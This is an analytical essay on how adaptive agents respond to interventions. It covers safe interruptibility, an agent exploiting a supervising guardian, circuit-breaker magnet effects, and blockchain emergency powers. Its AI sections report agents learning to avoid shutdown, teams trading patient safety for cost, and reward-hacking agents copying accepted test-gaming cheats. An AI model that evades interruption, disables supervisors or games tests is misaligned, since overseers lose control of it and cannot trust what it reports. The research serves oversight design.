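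Suppose θβ is 0.5 and suppliers expect inflation of 2%, its past average. If inflation reaches 4% one year, output is 1% above trend. If a government takes this for a stable trade-off and holds inflation at 4%, suppliers come to expect 4%, the term in brackets falls to zero, and output returns to trend. An erratic policy also weakens the effect of surprises, because suppliers come to attribute most price changes to general inflation. If local and general price changes have the same variance, θ is 1/2. If the variance of general changes triples, θ falls to 1/4, so the same surprise has half the effect.

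Lucas thought economists could hope to forecast how people would respond to a clearly announced rule, but not to a series of unexplained decisions, because an outsider cannot know what people expect from such decisions. His critique does not establish how much behaviour will change, and it does not affect guarantees that hold whatever the agents do, such as those for blocking controllable events.

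Agents that adapt may avoid intervention, come to rely on it, or act before it arrives.

### Avoiding intervention

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors for the same length of time. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. A trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than it gets for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner wants it to fetch boxes.

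In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong used a similar example to ask how an agent could learn its task without learning to prevent or seek interruptions. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to do what would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

Their first step is to treat an interruption as an action that a person makes the agent take, and not as an event in its surroundings. The result then depends on how the agent learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both value an action by its immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. Q-learning assumes that the best available action comes next, while Sarsa uses the action that the agent really takes next, even if a person forced it. Ignoring later rewards, the robot's estimates are:

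| Method | Going outside | Sorting | What the robot learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.6 | go outside |
| Sarsa | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.6 | stay indoors |

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to base its estimates on an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one forced by the interruption.

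The guarantee requires the agent to ignore some interruptions while it learns, because an agent that always obeyed might never find out what happens in the situations where people interrupt it. The chance that it obeys must approach 1 over time. One permitted schedule sets this chance to 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. With c = 0.1, it ignores only 0.7% but explores more slowly.

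A safely interruptible robot also keeps going out in the rain, so people have to keep fetching it. Sometimes an authority wants agents to take interruptions into account. For example, a robot whose owner switches it off at 2 a.m. every night should not start a delicate job at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled interruptions may require a completely different solution.

### When several agents learn

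An agent can also learn from interruptions of other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to do this when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam then can't brake safely if he needs to because of snow. Nobody ever interrupted Bob's car, so making each car safely interruptible by itself does not solve the problem.

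The original definition does not carry over to groups, because what is best for one agent depends on what the others do, and they are learning too. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that interruptions leave the agents able to keep trying every action in every situation. They also require that the probability of interruption not affect how an agent updates its own estimates, given the situation, that agent's action and all the agents' current estimates.

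They prove that joint-action learners, which observe every agent's action and keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions, meet this definition if they explore enough and their learning rule is "neutral". A rule is neutral if, once the situation, the joint action and the current estimates are known, neither the rule nor the experiences it uses depend on the probability of interruption. Q-learning is neutral, but standard Sarsa is not.

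The same conditions are not enough for independent learners, which see only their own actions. The proof uses a game in which agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and both earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Suppose B currently prefers 1 but chooses at random 20% of the time, so it plays 0 in 10% of rounds. An operator sometimes forces B to play 1.

| How often the operator forces B to play 1 | How often A earns 1 when it plays 0 |
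|---|---|
| never | 10% |
| half the time | 5% |
| 90% of the time | 1% |

A's estimate for action 0 falls although the game has not changed. A joint-action learner would keep one estimate for "both play 0", which always earns 1, and another for "A plays 0 and B plays 1", which always earns nothing. The operator changes how often each combination occurs but not its reward. However, large systems often use independent learners because there are too many combinations to keep an estimate for each.

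El Mhamdi and colleagues fix independent learning by sending every agent a signal after each step that shows whether any agent was interrupted. The agents discard the steps with interruptions. In the matching game, B plays 0 in 10% of the remaining steps, as it would without an operator.

Discarding data can itself mislead agents if the choice of what to discard depends on the outcome. For example, an operator who removed every trip that ended in a ditch would teach the agents that trips never end in ditches. The proof avoids this problem because an interruption depends on the situation beforehand, not the result. Even then, interruptions may push agents towards one of several equilibria by making some situations more common.

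Exploration also becomes harder, because in the worst case an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step. If each of ten agents independently ignores one interruption in ten, all ten explore at the same time only once in ten billion steps on average. Real operators will probably interrupt far less often. A larger limitation is that the proofs cover agents that store their estimates in tables. Most current agents use neural networks, which El Mhamdi and colleagues leave to future work.

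### Relying on a guardian

An agent can also have an incentive to be interrupted. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a program to drive in a simulator under the supervision of a guardian, a second program that already drove well. The guardian took over whenever the learner chose an action that the guardian would have been very unlikely to take. The learner earned rewards for progress along the road, even while the guardian was driving.

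When the learner received no penalty for takeovers, it learned to steer straight for the edge of the road, and the guardian took over extremely often. In tests without the guardian on 50 new road layouts, this learner completed none of its drives. A learner trained with a penalty for takeovers completed 85%, close to the guardian's 86%.

Peng and colleagues set a limit on takeovers per drive, then raised the penalty for a takeover while the learner exceeded the limit and lowered it while the learner stayed below. They also adjusted the penalty according to how long the excess had lasted and whether it was growing. Without these refinements, training became unstable and the success rate fell to 67%. The learner also learned a lot about driving from the takeovers. A version with no reward for progress, whose only feedback was when the guardian intervened, still completed 79% of its drives.

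This penalty gives the learner a motive to avoid intervention, which Orseau and Armstrong wanted to remove. The motive is harmless in the simulator because the guardian checks every action, so the learner can avoid takeovers only by driving acceptably. But a learner that could hide its actions or disable the guardian would have a reason to do so. Penalizing agents for interventions is therefore safest when they cannot evade the supervisor. Otherwise, a learning rule that ignores interruptions seems better, even though people will have to intervene more often.

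### Acting before a halt

Agents may also react to an intervention that has not happened yet. On 4 January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers for its stock markets. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. Falling prices triggered both halts that day and again three days later.

| | 4 January | 7 January |
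|---|---|---|
| 5% halt begins | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| 7% halt ends trading for the day | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

The times for 4 January come from SHINE's *Share trade halts after 7% plunge*. Those for 7 January come from *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) by HKEX, the Hong Kong exchange operator, and a second notice it issued when the market closed. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors on 4 January hurrying to sell before the second halt could stop them from selling. The regulator suspended the circuit breakers on the evening of 7 January. It said that they had amplified the market's swings, according to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) by BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

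Suppose an investor needs cash today, and being unable to sell would cost them the equivalent of 3 yuan per share. To sell immediately, they should accept up to 0.3 yuan less per share if the chance of a trading halt is 10%, and up to 1.5 yuan less if it is 50%. These sales push the index closer to the threshold for a halt, which gives other investors more reason to sell.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives this "magnet effect" from a market model in which investors anticipate the halt. As prices approach the threshold, volatility rises sharply and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supports these predictions. In the model, a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading shares risk and how much is irrational speculation.

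The evidence from China is mixed. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices take longer to adjust to new information. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a few shares that hit their individual daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull towards those ceilings was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the market-wide threshold. But another analysis of intraday trading found no magnet effect and concluded that the thresholds were not easy to reach.

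It is hard to separate fear of a halt from other reasons for selling when there were only four halts, on two days. The index might have fallen 7% on both days without a circuit breaker. Trading lasted only one minute after the first halt on 7 January, which fits the idea that investors had learned from 4 January, but one repetition cannot establish this. The theory and the accounts of investors rushing to sell make it likely that some sold in anticipation of a halt, but they don't show how much this added to the selling.

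The gap between the thresholds probably mattered too. When trading resumed in China, a further fall of about two percentage points was enough to close the market for the day, whereas the first two US thresholds are six points apart. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told MIT Sloan that regulators had designed circuit breakers largely by intuition and trial and error. Regulators cannot determine the best design from data collected before a circuit breaker exists, because traders are not yet racing to sell before a halt.

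### Experiments with AI agents

An experiment shows adaptation if agents behave differently in the same situation because of interventions they have seen or expect. But an intervention can also change results by disrupting agents that do not adapt.

Disruption is the more likely explanation for the results of Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) in *Agents' Last Doubt*. They trained a controller to override an AI agent that used software tools to carry out users' requests. At each decision, the controller could make the agent ask the user a question, look something up, take a reversible action or take an irreversible one. One version of the controller stayed in charge throughout. Another returned control to the agent for the rest of the task once it had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row.

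| Controller | Decisions overridden | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|
| Always in charge | 93% | −0.071 |
| Returns control | 23% | +0.034 |

For scale, the second version scored about 0.45 in a separate comparison. Across nine rules for when to intervene, those that intervened more often tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.77. The rules also differed in other ways, so frequency may not be the only cause.

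The agent's model was frozen, so it could not learn from the overrides. Liu and colleagues had trained the controller on the results of overriding the agent once and then letting it make its own choices. Those results do not show what happens when one override follows another. The Lucas critique describes a similar error, but here the estimates can fail even if the agent's habits stay the same. Critical errors, such as unauthorised irreversible actions, became more common wherever the researchers reported them for this version, so the higher score did not mean greater safety.

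In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared ways of organising a team. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same AI model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Even if it sent the other 73 home at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445.

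Teams tended to sacrifice more patients to save money than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower. With two of the other four models, the gap was only 1 and 5 points. The researchers tried several changes to the team, including a safety lead, a programmer with responsibility for the whole system's safety and authority to change anyone's code. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

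| Arrangement | Increase in share of cases caught, compared with the basic team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 points |
| Single agent | 24 points |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. More testing of the finished program and more attempts to fix the harm that testing revealed statistically accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit, although the AI that identified these factors in the records had access to each run's outcome. A safety lead alone helped less consistently across models than one combined with a specification. On a second task, recommending news articles, the combination nearly closed the gap for four of the five models.

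These comparisons show that assigning responsibility can work, but not how agents adapt to it, because each team worked under one arrangement from the start. Over many projects, the other programmers might come to rely on the safety lead and check less themselves, as the learner relied on its guardian, but the experiment does not test this.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of adaptation. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, about 80% of which ran on one model. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told to report any task they could not complete and not to write code to fit the tests. In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

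In the first team experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. About 96% copied it when it was marked "accepted" in the record, and 68% still copied it when they also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. The agents therefore responded to how the authority had treated someone else, but the reported penalty deterred fewer than a third of them.

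An AI reviewer also failed to stop agents from copying cheats. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. It is unclear how many would have cheated anyway. With an empty record, 6% of agents cheated in one group and 44% in another, whose members had read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. But agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test, and Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

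Warnings worked much better before the authority had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent warned the team in a chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that was labelled as accepted in the record. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from planted honest agents kept it to 12%. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

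The agents' models did not change during these experiments, so the agents adapted only through what they read. The effect still carried over to a new problem. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have a more lasting effect if they entered a shared memory or the data used to train later models.

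## Emergency powers in blockchain protocols

Thefts from blockchains provide hundreds of real cases in which an authority with limited powers faced someone with a strong motive to evade those powers. A blockchain is a record of ownership that many computers keep together by following the same rules. A protocol is a set of such rules, either for a whole blockchain or for a program that runs on one, such as an exchange or a lending service. Users value these systems partly because nobody can change the record at will, but this also means no bank can reverse a theft.

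If a thief exploits a mistake in a blockchain protocol's rules, the computers running it process the theft like any other transaction. Many protocols therefore let someone interrupt them. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) describes the usual method, an "emergency stop" function that lets developers, regulators or others pause or terminate a program. A pause increases safety but reduces liveness, since it also stops honest users. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a survey of 166 blockchains in which 16 could freeze funds and another 19 could add this ability with fairly small changes.

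### Scope and trigger holders

Elem and Talmon classify emergency powers by their scope and by who can trigger them. The scope can be a whole network, one asset wherever people hold it, one protocol, one feature of a protocol (such as new loans), or particular accounts. They distinguish three kinds of trigger holder:

| Trigger holder | Example |
|---|---|
| Key holders: a fixed set of people or companies | In January 2026, Tether, which issues a digital dollar, froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. |
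| A council with a limited mandate | In October 2024, the council of the lender Radiant Capital paused it on three blockchains, about two hours after the start of a $50 million theft. |
| A vote or other collective decision | In May 2025, 90.9% of the voting stake on the Sui network backed an upgrade to recover $162 million stolen from the exchange Cetus. |

The boundaries between types of trigger holder are not always clear. Before the vote on Sui, the validators, who run the computers that process transactions, had frozen the stolen money by refusing the thief's transactions. Elem and Talmon count this as an action by a council, but count a halt by the validators of another network, BNB Chain, as an action by key holders.

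When the exchange Bybit listed VeChain among networks with hidden freezing abilities, VeChain disputed the description, saying its validators enforce a blocklist its community voted for in 2019. A single administrator with a key could freeze the same accounts, but users would have much less reason to accept the freeze.

### What a faster trigger is worth

Elem and Talmon compare powers by their expected cost:

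expected cost = standing cost + Σ probability of attack × (time to contain it × damage rate + disruption)

The sum covers every kind of attack the designer expects. The standing cost is what the protocol loses by having the power, even if nobody ever uses it, for example because investors trust the protocol less. Disruption is the harm an intervention does to people uninvolved in the attack.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an attack that costs $10 million an hour. Key holders could contain it in half an hour and a council in an hour and a quarter, but containing it would take three days if it required a vote. The expected loss with key holders is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = $0.25 million a year. The table adds invented figures for the other costs, including $2 million for the disruption from each intervention.

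| Yearly cost in $ million | Key holders | Council | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to attackers | 0.25 | 0.625 | 36 |
| Expected disruption | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standing cost | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.85 | 1.225 | 36.2 |

The council is cheapest here because the key holders' extra speed saves only $375,000 a year, while their standing cost is $1 million higher. The key holders would be the better choice if the chance of an attack were above about 13% a year.

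The $36 million figure assumes that the thief can keep stealing for three days. A protocol that holds $50 million would be empty after five hours, so its expected loss would be 0.05 × 50 = $2.5 million, the same as with no emergency power. A vote would then only add its own costs, unless it could still recover the money. Late action can help if the stolen money has not left the network. In *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network*, White describes a halt in September 2026 after someone withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin (some $320 million) without authorisation. The halt made it harder to cash out through the network's link to Bitcoin.

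The model also counts disruption once per intervention, however long it lasts. Elem and Talmon argue that extending a pause from one hour to three does not triple its reach, but a longer pause can harm the same people more. Someone who has to repay a loan, for example, may be able to wait an hour but not a day. Their formula for disruption multiplies the share of activity stopped by one minute's trading volume and a factor for the community's culture. If a network trades $1.44 billion a day and the factor is 1, the disruption from a complete halt comes to $1 million whether it lasts ten minutes or a week.

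### Evidence from 705 incidents

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. Ten were economic collapses, such as that of the exchange FTX, which no pause could have prevented. In another 94, including phishing and frauds by developers, there was also no useful point at which to intervene. An emergency power could in theory have helped in the remaining 601 incidents, which had losses of $9.6 billion. Someone used such a power in 130 of them, and Elem and Talmon examined 52 interventions closely.

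| Trigger holder | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

The order of these times is plausible, because larger groups take longer to agree. But the times are measured from the first credible alert, so they leave out any delay in noticing the attack. In 2022, nobody noticed a $625 million theft from the Ronin network for six days, and a faster trigger would not have helped during that time.

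The success rates are much harder to interpret. They appear to be the average share of money saved, since the rate for Sui is 73% and validators there froze $162 million of $220 million. The 87.8% for votes is an average of just five cases. In two of them, Sui and a rule change on the Gnosis network, someone else had frozen the money before the vote. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that these votes mostly recovered money rather than stopping attacks, so the figure is not evidence that a vote can stop a thief.

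With nine council cases, a single case can move the average by up to 11 percentage points. The 16-point gap between councils and key holders could therefore come from two unusual cases or a few doubtful classifications, although Elem and Talmon call councils a "sweet spot". Councils may also tend to govern larger protocols with better monitoring.

The choice of cases adds to the uncertainty. Elem and Talmon selected the 52 interventions because they were well documented, and checked the documentation partly against the protocols' own reports, which are probably fuller for interventions that worked. *Legitimate Overrides*, a forum post announcing the data, counts 137 interventions instead of 130 and reports a success rate that rose from 10.9% in 2024 to 82.5% in 2025. The post attributes the rise to a more professional industry, but if the rate is weighted by money, one or two large cases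 could produce it.

Fewer than 50 of the 601 incidents account for about 80% of the losses. That concentration is enough to justify planning for rare disasters, whether or not the losses follow a power law, a mathematical curve on which extreme losses are fairly common. Elem and Talmon say a statistical test confirms that they do. The test measures the largest gap between the data and the curve, and they report a p-value below 0.001. In the usual version of this test, a value that low counts against their claim, because data from a true power law would almost never fit so badly.

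Narrow interventions did about as well as broad ones. Those aimed at accounts or single features saved 43.5% of the money on average, and those aimed at whole protocols or networks saved 40.4%. This suggests that an authority does not need to halt all users to stop a theft. But Elem and Talmon did not measure how much disruption the interventions caused, and people may choose broad interventions when an attack is already worse.

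Some attacks finish within a single transaction, before any person can respond. The Credible Layer, a system the Linea network began to adopt in January 2026, simulates each transaction beforehand and drops it if it would break a rule written by a protocol's developers. One such rule forbids any single transaction from making a healthy loan account open to liquidation. Like Schneider's security monitors, the system prevents a harmful step, but only if someone has written a rule against it.

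### The Balancer attack

Balancer is an exchange on which people trade against pools of tokens that other users have deposited. Traditionally, it could pause each new type of pool only during the first six months, so that its pools would eventually be unstoppable. Its contributors changed their minds after a theft in 2023. *Payload PR*, a proposal from April 2024, argues that the ability to pause every affected pool would have prevented all the losses. The proposal introduced v6 of one type of pool, with a four-year pause window. Users can still withdraw their money from a paused pool but cannot trade with it.

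The six-month pause window for the previous version, v5, had already closed and the proposal could not reopen it, but people kept using the old pools. *Emergency Sub-dao Activity Q4 2024*, a report on Balancer's emergency council, mentions a troubled v5 pool that the council could not pause because the window had closed.

On 3 November 2025, an attacker exploited a rounding error in the code. According to ForkLog, tiny discrepancies accumulated over certain trades until the attacker could manipulate a pool's balances and withdraw other people's money. Rekt's *Balancer* gives a timeline:

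| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:46 a.m. | Hypernative, a security firm, detects abnormal trades. |
| about 8:07 a.m. | Its automatic system has paused all the v6 pools it can. |
| about 8:20 a.m. | Another firm estimates the losses at $70.8 million. |
| 8:39 a.m. | The first copycat attack begins. |

Nobody could pause the v5 pools, which suffered most of the damage. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* gives the final figures from Balancer's own investigation. The attack took $121.1 million, of which various people recovered or protected $45.7 million.

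The two versions come close to a natural experiment, because they had the same flaw and only one could still be paused. But the comparison doesn't show how much a pause would have saved in the v5 pools. The attacker had about 20 minutes before the v6 pause, and may have taken much of the $70.8 million by then. A pause would at least have protected what was left from the attacker and the copycats.

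Several other authorities tried to limit the damage. Berachain, a network whose exchange used Balancer's code, stopped completely about two hours after the attack began and recovered $12.86 million. The Sonic network froze the attacker's accounts within two hours, but the attacker had signed a permission that let an unfrozen account move the money, and 78.5% of it was still taken out. A determined agent would look for similar gaps in any supervisor's controls.

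StakeWise, whose tokens were among those stolen, had a seven-member council that could destroy and create tokens. It destroyed the tokens in the thief's wallet and issued replacements to an account it controlled, which recovered $20.7 million. It then began a vote to give up this power. On Gnosis, a board stopped the main tokens from leaving the network, and a month later the community approved a change to the network's rules that recovered $9.4 million.

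Elem and Talmon conclude that the right to pause a protocol should expire only after the protocol has met security milestones, such as a long period in which a bug bounty turns up nothing critical. This seems better than a fixed date, but they warn that audits cover only known kinds of flaw. A protocol can therefore meet every milestone and still contain an unknown kind of flaw.

### What does an unused power cost?

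Balancer had let its pause rights expire to win its users' trust. Whether that was a bad bargain depends on how much the trust was worth, which nobody has measured well. Elem and Talmon estimate the standing cost as

market value × discount × (1 − sentiment)

The discount is the share of its value that a protocol loses because the emergency power exists. A program scores the sentiment of posts from −1 to 1 based on their wording. For a protocol worth $100 million with a 1% discount, the standing cost is $0.79 million using the score for posts about StakeWise's rescue (0.210), and $1.20 million using the score for posts about an intervention at the lender Aave (−0.201).

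The discount matters far more than the sentiment, since raising the discount from 1% to 5% multiplies the cost by five. Elem and Talmon have no data on the discount, and the forum post includes a question for readers about what discount each kind of power should carry. They say the standing cost is more useful for structuring a decision than as a number anyone can estimate with confidence.

The sentiment scores are also weak evidence. Of the 271 posts scored, 148 come from general discussions on Twitter, not from any of the seven incidents. One incident has only three posts. The reported average of 0.028 is the mean of ten group scores, and weighting each post equally reduces it to 0.007. A program that scores wording may also count anger at a theft as anger at the response. Elem and Talmon say the scores validate their prediction that public approval lowers the standing cost, but they never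 measured a cost that approval could have lowered.

A better test might compare the token prices of similar protocols before and after one of them gives up a power. That protocol's token could gain or lose value relative to the others. Elem and Talmon suggest that banks and other regulated firms may pay more for a system in which someone can intervene, which would make the standing cost negative.

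Protocols also lose trust when nobody can intervene. Harrison (2026) reports in *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack* that Marcus Hardt, the head of Balancer Labs, proposed closing the exchange in September 2026. Hardt had underestimated how long the attack would discourage people from using Balancer. By then, users had $58 million in it, down from over $3 billion at its peak in 2021, though the attack cannot explain the whole decline. Two weeks before the proposal, someone had stolen over $200,000 from Balancer's oldest pools, which nobody can pause either.

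### Capture and misuse

Critics of emergency powers worry more about who might end up using them than about investors' feelings. Thieves had compromised some of the keys that controlled the Radiant Capital protocol, so after the pause Radiant had to remove the signers who held those keys.

Making a council faster can also make it easier to capture. Balancer's *Emergency subDAO* explains that Balancer lowered the number of council members who must agree from four of seven to three, so that the council could respond sooner. Suppose each member independently has a 50% chance of being reachable within ten minutes and a 5% chance of having had their key stolen. The change then raises the chance that enough members can be reached within ten minutes from 50% to about 77%, but it also raises the chance that enough keys have been stolen to control the council from about 0.02% to about 0.4%.

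| Members who must agree | Chance that enough are reachable | Chance that a thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 50% | 0.02% |
| 3 of 7 | 77% | 0.38% |

The change makes a quick response much more likely, but it also makes capture about 20 times as likely. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a captured council could do. Balancer limited the potential damage by also withdrawing a permission that a captured council could have used to permanently impair the protocol.

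Votes can also be captured, because anyone can buy voting tokens. In *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, White describes an attacker who spent $20,200 on tokens of Neutron, a declining network, and gained enough votes to take over two applications that held $9.5 million. The attacker escaped with $1.8 million before a small group of validators limited the loss by pausing Neutron and then the larger Cosmos Hub network, which stayed closed for about 24 hours. During the pause, the validators moved the attacker's remaining Cosmos tokens to a wallet controlled by several companies.

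Someone who can pressure a keyholder doesn't need to steal the key. Balancer's 2024 proposal acknowledged that its four-year window for pausing pools might invite outsiders to force the exchange to pause them and keep them paused. Tether can use its control over its digital dollars to stop a thief or enforce a government's sanctions, and people who approve of one use may object to the other.

Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies. Elem and Talmon compare these powers with states of emergency in democracies, and note that Israel has renewed its own since 1948. They recommend that councils lose their powers unless voters regularly renew them. Lido, a service that lets people earn interest on the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, builds such limits into its code. Lido's *GateSeal* explains that the code fixes in advance which committee can trigger a pause, which contracts it can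 pause, how long the pause lasts and when the power expires. But Lido warns that the pause may end before its token holders can decide what to do next.

### Freezing quickly and releasing slowly

On Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, a council acts quickly and a vote decides what happens afterwards. On 18 April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from the protocol Kelp. Late on 20 April, Arbitrum's Security Council froze the part on its network, worth about $71 million, as The Block reported in *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Only a vote can release the money.

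In a discussion on Arbitrum's forum, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), one user supported the freeze because waiting for a vote would have meant losing everything. But the user objected that Arbitrum had published no criteria for using the power, and asked what would prevent its use in a less clear case. This is a good objection because users cannot tell whether a council has exceeded an unwritten mandate. Elem and Talmon likewise recommend that protocols publish their criteria before an incident.

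The council used its powers twice more in October 2026. On 2 October, it blocked the activation of new programs written for Stylus, one of Arbitrum's programming systems, to guard against attacks by AI. Existing programs kept running, according to *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동* (채, 2026). On 30 October, after a theft of about $6.5 billion from the exchange Binance, it froze about $30 million of the stolen funds.

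The October freeze affected only a few accounts. To carry it out, the council temporarily rewrote the program that connects Arbitrum to Ethereum, moved the money out of the suspected thief's accounts, and then restored the program. The council could presumably move anyone's money the same way, so classifying interventions by what they affected can make a power look narrower than it is. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, accordingly treats the freeze as a question of who controls upgrades to the network.

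Binance asked for its money back on 5 November and expected the procedure to take about 49 days, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). It promised unlimited cover for any legal claims against the council's members. In December, the vote met the minimum turnout of 150 million tokens, with 160.6 million in favour, as CoinLab reported in *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). A seven-week procedure would be too slow to stop a thief, but the delay matters much less once the money is frozen, and it gives other claimants time to object.

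The council could reach less than 0.5% of what the thieves had taken from Binance. Binance said that authorities across the industry had frozen over $3 billion. But thieves adapt by moving to assets that nobody can freeze. 品傳媒 reports that the Binance thieves exchanged about 80% of one stolen currency for bitcoin to avoid a freeze. White reports in *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals* that the issuers of the two main digital dollars froze only $318,000 of the $387.5 million stolen from the exchange Bitget, because the thieves had already converted most of the money.

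Bitcoin has no council to appeal to, so Binance's lawyers obtained a worldwide freezing order from a court. They sent it to about 23,500 bitcoin addresses by attaching it to tiny payments, as Lyon (2026) describes in *Binance uses crypto dust to freeze $6.5B in stolen bitcoin*. The order cannot stop the thieves from moving the coins, but it may deter businesses that a court can punish, such as exchanges, from accepting them.
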